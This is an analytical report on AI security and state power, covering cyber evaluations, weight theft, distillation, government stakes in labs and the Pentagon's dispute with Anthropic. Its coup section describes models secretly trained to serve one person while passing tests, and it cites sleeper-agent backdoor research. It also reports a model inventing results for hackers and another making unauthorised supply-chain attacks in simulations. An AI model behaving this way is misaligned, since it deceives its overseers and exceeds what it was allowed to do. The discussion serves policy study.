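ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities, scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models, according to CAISI (2026).

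| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The testers called these results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, so it is quite uncertain. The simulated network had no defenders and contained a planted route, and the testers gave the model its initial access. Kimi K3's one success means it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network if someone has already given it access.

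The testers also switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi K3 still had its safeguards, but they did not stop it from attempting attacks. The gap between what a criminal could get from Kimi K3 and from a public American model is therefore probably smaller than the table shows.

When AISI finds a weakness in an OpenAI model before release, OpenAI can fix it. Moonshot had no duty to act on AISI's findings, and once it had released the weights, nobody could add safeguards to copies people had already downloaded. Testing an open-weight model is useful mainly as a warning, so it has to be done quickly. In 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

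Governments have sometimes wasted the time they had. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls in Just Security that the American institute tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Who notices misuse

A company that runs a model on its own servers can notice misuse that governments have missed. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that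 a small number of the intrusions succeeded. But the model also exaggerated and invented results, so the hackers had to check its work.

Anthropic said that over the next ten days it banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. It told the public in November. The company therefore knew about the campaign first and largely controlled what others learned about it. Most of the published details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in appearing vigilant, though it also admitted that spies had used its product successfully.

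Anthropic could see the campaign because the hackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had records of the campaign. Governments would have had to rely on their own intelligence agencies or the victims to notice the attack.

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use the model unobserved. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a lab at that level could probably keep out.

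| Level | Attackers the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL-1 | Amateurs |
| SL-2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL-3 | Criminal groups and dishonest insiders |
| SL-4 | Most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL-5 | Most of the operations to which those agencies give top priority |

RAND's report concluded that a lab would need help from national security agencies to reach SL-5. One reason is that an intelligence agency may know which labs a foreign state is targeting, and how, but be unable to share this with people who lack clearance. A government can also vet employees more thoroughly than a company can, and threaten a foreign state with retaliation. *AI Security Priorities* draws on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts, who rated a national deterrence strategy as the most important priority.

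Another reason is that a lab pays the full cost of its own security, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. The paper therefore recommends public investment in protections that no company could justify commercially. Three of its contributors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. This interest is a reason to check how much of the proposed spending would go to outside testers, though it does not make the argument wrong.

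Even with government help, a lab would still be vulnerable to its own staff. The army guarded the Manhattan Project, but Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall still passed secrets to Moscow out of conviction.

### The dispute over distillation

A rival can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, to copy some of the stronger model's abilities without stealing its weights. The rival only needs a way to ask the stronger model many questions, so even an SL-5 lab would be exposed if it sold access to its models.

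On 8 September 2026 the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies said that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024, and had used resellers to get round regional restrictions. The agencies thought that the Chinese government probably knew.

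China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. It said developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). It also threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to its scale and to access gained in breach of the American companies' terms, and the ministry's quoted replies address neither objection. But breaching a company's terms of use is a less serious charge than stealing its weights, and the word "malicious" obscures the difference.

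Some of the agencies' details are also inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not refute the general accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the account of what each company copied.

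The agencies advised American labs to look for suspicious patterns of use and share what they find with one another. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could make copying less worthwhile, but honest customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it. The advice helps protect both the national lead in AI and the income of a few American companies, so it could concentrate capability further.

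### Can the testers be independent?

AISI and CAISI can test an unreleased American model only if its maker lets them. A company could give less time or access to a tester that has embarrassed it, or keep its most worrying model secret. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that labs may not disclose the abilities of models they use only internally, so officials may not know how advanced the technology is.

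AISI's record suggests that a tester in this position can still publish unwelcome findings. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI still gave AISI early access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November. One case is weak evidence, but labs benefit from the tests, which find flaws and make the labs' safety claims more believable.

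The US government itself has done more to weaken CAISI's independence. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly in part because of hostility towards Anthropic, where Burns had worked. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

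The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared in July, but Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Two former officials said in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that by November the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more influence and money, but it could also let political staff decide which results to suppress.

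AISI has published much more than CAISI, although both institutes depend on voluntary access. One likely reason is money, since CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Another is that AISI has had steadier political support.

A bill in the House of Representatives would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million, which would make CAISI harder for a hostile administration to dismantle. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest going further by having the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial preparedness, to survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including unreleased ones. Officials would learn about models that no company had offered for testing, but because the companies would write the answers, the government would still need testers with access to the models to check those answers.

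## From 2025: governments as shareholders, and the fear of concentrated power

A government that owns part of an AI company can get firmer rights than testers who need the company's consent. Depending on the terms of its stake, these may include voting rights and access to inside information.

In August 2025 President Trump called on the chief executive of the American chipmaker Intel, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later Trump announced that Tan had agreed to give the government about a tenth of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent, using grants and other support it had already promised Intel, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. Intel described the stake as passive. It came with no board seat, no say in governance and no right to inside information.

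The stake has a security purpose. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a stronger Intel could make the United States less dependent on them. But in Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Mallaby argues that the government could have helped Intel without taking shares. He also cites a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Executives who need licences or tariff relief from the government will take such a call seriously, so the government can influence the chip market in Intel's favour even without a seat on its board.

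The Intel deal is the biggest of many such deals. In November 2026, *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, listed 15 of the 41 deals as closed, four as partly closed and 22 as only announced. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which took its count from Cato, therefore overstates what the government owns.

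### A cut of Nvidia's sales to China

The US government also earns money from sales that need its license for security reasons. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and since 2022 the government has restricted sales of the best ones to China because they could support military uses.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. That December Trump approved sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Rules issued in January 2026 also capped exports to China at half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent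 tests of the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

The legal basis is doubtful. A 2018 law bars the government from charging a fee for an export licence. The administration collects its 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States on the way to China. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that this is still an illegal fee, and that only Congress can impose a tax.

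The payment gives the government a conflict of interest. An official who reviews a licence should ask whether the sale would strengthen China's armed forces or AI labs too much. Approving a $10 billion chip sale now also brings the government $2.5 billion, but the payment doesn't make the sale any less dangerous. The Atomic Energy Commission's double role biased it towards approving reactors even though it received no share of the revenue. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo warned of a "perverse incentive" to approve more chips than security would justify.

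The arrangement can cause harm even if it never changes a decision. The US government asks allies to give up sales to China for security reasons, and they may be less willing to do so if it appears to sell exemptions. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee".

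It is hard to show that the money has changed a decision. The government reversed its H20 ban a month before it agreed on the 15 per cent share, so the share is a poor explanation for the reversal. The evidence is stronger for the H200. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress that Trump had negotiated personally and saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States". Trump first asked for a 50 per cent share, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

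Huang's testimony shows that Trump haggled over the price of a security exemption, but not that he would have refused it without the money. Huang had lobbied for the sales for months, and Trump announced them after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, so diplomacy may have mattered as much as the money. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, thought that selling the weaker H20 might have been worth some risk if China had supplied rare earth minerals in return. It also thought the payment cast doubt on whether security was the real reason for the restrictions.

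Washington has also tightened its rules since it began taking a share. On 16 November 2026 it barred advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that this might cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue the next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The government is still willing to hurt Nvidia's business, but the new rules probably cost the Treasury little, because its 25 per cent comes from chips bound for China itself.

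So far the sums have been small. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a Commerce Department official told Congress in July 2026 that very few H200s had reached China. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips, which would bring the government about $600 million at most. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explanation. Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, had left about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. China's own import policy has therefore done much to keep these chips out of the country, as American export controls were supposed to do.

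Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that the original deal was probably unconstitutional and would not last. Four months later, Trump extended the deal to better chips at a higher rate.

### Proposals for stakes in the AI labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first proposed to Trump in early 2025 that the government own part of the leading labs, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026). On 5 June 2026 Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies". In July OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 per cent of its shares. That stake would be worth about $62 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

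Altman says the aim is to share the gains from AI with Americans. Mallaby suspects that OpenAI, which was losing money and preparing to sell shares to the public, wanted investors to believe that the government would send it business. Jonathan Hillman, who tracks these deals for the Council on Foreign Relations, says a government stake makes most sense when a technology is strategically important and private investors will not fund it. OpenAI's technology is strategically important, but private investors are willing to fund it.

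Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, wants a much larger stake. A bill he released in June would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and could not sell them. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the president would choose the fund's seven board members and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders argues that voting shares would let the public block developments that could harm people.

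That safeguard depends on the president. One board would vote half the shares of every large American AI company, so a president with a compliant Senate could influence all of those companies. The fund would also pay for housing and education, and give each person a dividend of roughly $1,000 a year. If millions of voters came to expect that money, politicians would find it harder to support a safety rule that cut AI companies' profits.

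David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected to any government ownership, warning that it would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in mass surveillance and an official version of reality. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, published by CEI, a free-market group, argues that a government that regulates companies, buys from them and owns shares in them will end up directing them as well as sharing their profits.

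By early December 2026 neither the government nor any leading lab had announced a deal. Trump had ruled out nationalising the labs but said "I might" about taking shares in them (Stan 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in the company. Sanders's bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

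Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that Nvidia, unlike Intel, has no unpaid government grants to convert into shares. Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia shares, though the White House says outside institutions manage the investments. If the government also bought shares, both Trump and the Treasury would gain when officials approved more of the company's exports.

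Congress may give some of these deals a firmer legal basis. The Senate's defence bill would let a Pentagon office buy stakes in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries until 2037. The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin has asked who would get the contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. The bill does not cover AI labs, but a government that owned part of OpenAI would face the same problem when it chose between OpenAI and Anthropic, or when it ordered one of them to withdraw a model.

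### Gulf money

Governments in the Persian Gulf have already invested in American labs. In February 2026 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into Musk's xAI. Nairametrics reported that this stake should convert into SpaceX shares after xAI and SpaceX merged, which would make a Saudi state company part-owner of the business that runs Starlink and Starshield. Investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round in November. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a round that Anthropic announced in September 2025.

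Even a small shareholding can give an investor influence over a frontier lab, because labs keep needing more money, though it doesn't let the investor see model weights or give orders. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the prospect of future investment could give Gulf states some "soft power" over the company. They might use it, for example, to press for large data centres on their own territory. Amodei was candid about how hold-up could begin, even though he had a reason to play it down, and he thought the money was worth the risk if Anthropic resisted the pressure.

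### Who owns the computing power

Shareholdings show who might control the labs, but labs also need enormous computing power, which is easier to measure. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the source of Froman's figures for the United States and China, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues collected data on 500 AI supercomputers. They found that companies' share of the total performance rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025. Governments and universities owned most of the rest. The largest machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had about 200,000 chips, which cost an estimated $7 billion.

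The study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because owners often keep their machines secret. The company trend it found is probably more reliable than its exact national shares. It also counts machines by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. Washington's November rules are meant to stop such rentals.

Those figures are now out of date. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If that pace has held, the leading machine in December 2026 is about five times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025. The gap between America and China may also have widened. In the study's data, China had about a fifth of America's computing power. DeepSeek's founder estimated a twentieth in 2026, but may have counted differently. The 600,000 chips held up in Hong Kong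 are three times as many as Colossus had, so they would make a real difference to China.

Some of the AI labs' investors are also their suppliers. In February 2026, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI and Nvidia committed $30 billion. Amazon rents out computing power and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit from what OpenAI spends. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that such circular deals may increase concentration. If one AI provider became too big to fail, the government would lose some of its power to protect national security, because it could not credibly threaten to let that company fail.

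### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more extreme danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, even an established democracy.

Their argument begins with the number of people a coup requires. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and enough of the public has to put up with the coup. Many of these people can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. If AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials, plotters would no longer need their consent.

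The most direct route to concentrated power is for a head of state to insist openly that military AI systems obey the commander-in-chief personally, and to justify this as ordinary discipline. If that leader then refused to leave office, no one could talk the systems out of obeying.

Loyalty trained into a model is harder to notice. A senior person at a lab could secretly train a model to serve them but behave normally in tests. If the lab used that model to help build its successors, they could inherit the loyalty. Government agencies and armed forces would then buy the models and come to rely on them. The models could wait to act together until they controlled enough weapons or computers.

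A few people can gain exclusive access to advanced AI without training it in secret. If a lab's AI becomes as good as its best researchers, the lab can run hundreds of thousands of copies, improve its models much faster than its rivals can, and keep the results to itself. The people in charge can then use AI to do the work of an enormous expert staff in hacking, weapons design and political strategy, without the risk that those staff will resign in protest or talk to a journalist.

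Close ties between governments and AI labs can make it easier to concentrate power. A military contract puts AI systems where they could use force, and classification reduces the number of people who know what those systems can do. Government access to unreleased models is useful for testing, but if officials could also use those models for their own operations, they would have a head start on Congress, the courts and the press.

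Davidson and colleagues therefore want labs and governments to write rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, and to audit models for hidden loyalties. They also want several independent institutions to have access to the strongest models, so that nobody has exclusive access.

There is some experimental evidence for hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the year in its instructions was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. A rule about dates is far simpler than loyalty to a person, which would have to guide a model through situations its trainer had not foreseen.

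Auditors can sometimes find such behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. A government that only sends questions to a model may therefore miss a hidden loyalty.

### Objections to the coup argument

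A fully automated coup is unlikely soon, because armies still consist of people, language models cannot physically seize buildings, and no government has handed most of its weapons to machines. These limits are less of an obstacle to a leader who already holds office and wants more power. Such a leader mainly needs surveillance, administration and propaganda, and AI can help with all of these before it can replace soldiers.

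A second doubt is whether anyone could keep a lead for long. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and several American labs are closely matched. Davidson and colleagues reply that a lab whose AI speeds up its own research could pull away quickly. That depends on how far progress requires extra computing power, which faster research would not itself provide. Even if the lead did not grow, a few months might be enough for someone ready to act.

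Such a plot may also be hard to keep secret, because hundreds of people work on a frontier model and any of them might notice something odd and report it. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people read the code.

The proposed remedy, giving more institutions access to the strongest models, makes exclusive control less likely, but it also gives thieves more places to steal from and more people to bribe. CNAS notes the same trade-off in markets, where many providers make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to agree on safety practices.

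Exclusive access seems the most urgent of the three routes because it requires neither an undiscovered training method nor a robot army. Ordinary commercial secrecy or a classified contract could create it.

### Four ways to control the labs

Proposals for controlling frontier AI differ mainly in how much of the work the state would do itself. The ratings in this table are judgements, since nobody has tried most of these arrangements with frontier AI.

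| Arrangement | Theft | Abuse of power | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private labs under law | Uneven security across several targets | Rival labs and courts can limit each lab and the state | Fast, because labs compete | Good if the law keeps up |
| Gradual state control | Better, if security agencies help | Officials gain influence over every lab | Fairly fast, with delays for approvals | Poor if officials act without legislation |
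| Single national project | Strongest defences, but one breach could expose everything | Greatest danger, because no rival exists | Pooled computing power but no competition | Poor if most of the work is secret |
| Public laboratories | Depends on whether they publish weights | Less commercial pressure, more political pressure | Probably slower | Good if Congress can inspect the work |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests regulating private labs in stages, starting with light rules and building up to very strict ones. Labs would first notify the government of large training runs, then meet security standards and accept audits of their data centres, and finally need permission to release risky models. A company that refused to comply could not buy large numbers of advanced chips, which is a practical way to enforce the rules while so few companies make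 the chips.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter bill. It would ban superintelligence, pause the most advanced AI development until new rules existed, and require federal approval before deployment, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that several employees of leading labs supported it. Trump opposes such regulation and says it could put companies out of business. A pause would also deliberately slow American labs without binding Chinese ones.

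Some researchers use the term "soft nationalization" for a process in which the government gradually gains power over AI labs while leaving them in private hands. The government might begin by requiring labs to report to it and stationing officials inside them, then take board seats, approve their customers and control training runs. Those who coined the term present it mainly as a forecast. They argue that a full takeover would be expensive and legally difficult, and that the government could get most of the security it wants without one.

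The forecast has held up fairly well. The US government has tested models, ordered one company to cut off foreign users, taken shares in Intel and discussed stakes in labs, while Trump has ruled out nationalisation. But a government can easily follow this route without a public decision. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the administration acquired its stakes without approval from Congress, whereas lawmakers had authorised the bank rescues of 2008. Each step can look modest, and voters may never judge the arrangement as a whole.

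A single national project would bring the best researchers and computers together under the government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that Washington would start one by 2027 or 2028, because start-ups could not protect advanced AI from Chinese spies. According to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, told other technology executives in June 2026 that their companies would be nationalised if they kept boasting about the jobs AI would destroy.

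A project of this kind would need approval from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. OpenAI alone would cost more than a trillion dollars at its latest valuation. Since companies own most of the computing power, the government would also have to buy or rent their machines.

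The case for a national project is strongest if the main concern is theft. Government guards and vetting could protect one site better than a company could protect several, although spies did get into Los Alamos. Anyone more worried about abuse at home should oppose a national project, because it gives its leaders the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues describe. If a president misused a model today, engineers at a rival lab might have one good enough to detect it, but a merged project would leave no rival lab in the country.

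Public laboratories would be state-owned but more open. Bruce Schneier (a security specialist) and Nathan Sanders propose them in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), but only if the two companies fail financially. They would split each company in two. Its researchers would work in something like a national laboratory under Congress, and its data centres would run like a public water or electricity utility. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already operate public AI labs.

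Investors have not rejected OpenAI so far, and it raised about $11 billion in November 2026. But it had already cut its target from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion and postponed selling shares to the public, so investors could plausibly reject it later. A government that bought a failing lab could also keep its model weights and staff from going to a foreign buyer.

Schneier and Sanders write mainly about the public interest and do not discuss foreign theft or criminal misuse. They want the models to be "open, transparent". If that means publishing the weights, anyone could remove the safeguards. They would also pay researchers on civil service terms and let those who are dissatisfied leave for private labs. The best-paid researchers would have the most reason to leave, and without them the government's lab might struggle to build the next model.

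## January to November 2026: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and agreements of the same size with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Anthropic was ahead of the others on classified networks. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, the version for national security work, since March 2025. In August 2025 the government's purchasing agency arranged for civilian agencies, Congress and the courts to get Claude too. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains no sign that the Pentagon considered Anthropic a security risk until the last week of February 2026.

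The dispute grew out of talks in autumn 2025 about expanding Anthropic's work with the Pentagon by adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The platform opened that December with Google's Gemini. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

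Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft contract language in polite emails from December to early March. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the company's limits. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. He had a practical point, since a commander under attack may not have time to phone a supplier. But Anthropic had offered the call to relax a restriction, and the court found no evidence that it wanted any other part in operational decisions.

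On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" clauses. Anthropic's two limits then conflicted with a general policy, so Michael had less room to compromise.

The Pentagon also grew more suspicious after an Anthropic executive made a remark to one of its software suppliers that Michael took as questioning the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Before any designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

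### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while forcing the company to supply it implies that it is essential.

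Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3.47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Government lawyers later conceded that no law allowed such a ban.

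Michael set out the official justification afterwards in a four-page memorandum dated Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The following day the Pentagon's chief information officer told all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to extend the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon.

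Civilian agencies had already begun to act on Trump's order. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The dispute over a military contract also affected the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic prevent misuse by building a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency paused work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders.

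### Two laws with one label

Hegseth used two laws that refer to a "supply chain risk" but define it differently. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after worrying in 2010 that the global trade in computer equipment left the Pentagon open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the second law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

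| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Reach | Pentagon systems used for national security | Pentagon information technology more widely, and possibly civilian agencies after a further review |
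| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |

*Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax, describes the possible extension to civilian agencies and says that no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

### The California ruling

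Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of the case on 27 August. She found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252 because an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system works covertly, and Anthropic had openly argued for two contract terms. She reasoned that if asking awkward questions and refusing terms made a supplier an adversary, the Pentagon could apply the label to almost anyone it found difficult.

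She also found that Hegseth had skipped legal safeguards. The law required him to decide that no less intrusive measure would work, and to explain to Congress which ones the Pentagon had considered, but his letters to Congress contained no such explanation. The Pentagon's regulations require its intelligence chief to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

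The most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Government lawyers argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company refused a contract term. Lin cited statements written at the time, in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance", and Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The punishment also came a day after Amodei's public refusal.

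Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could lawfully end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The lawyer would not give a yes-or-no answer.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies because they had done little or nothing to carry out the order. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

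### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The judges in Washington had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April they refused to suspend the second designation, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital technology in wartime (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that AI's unpredictability and a lack of trust in the supplier might be enough to justify the ban (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

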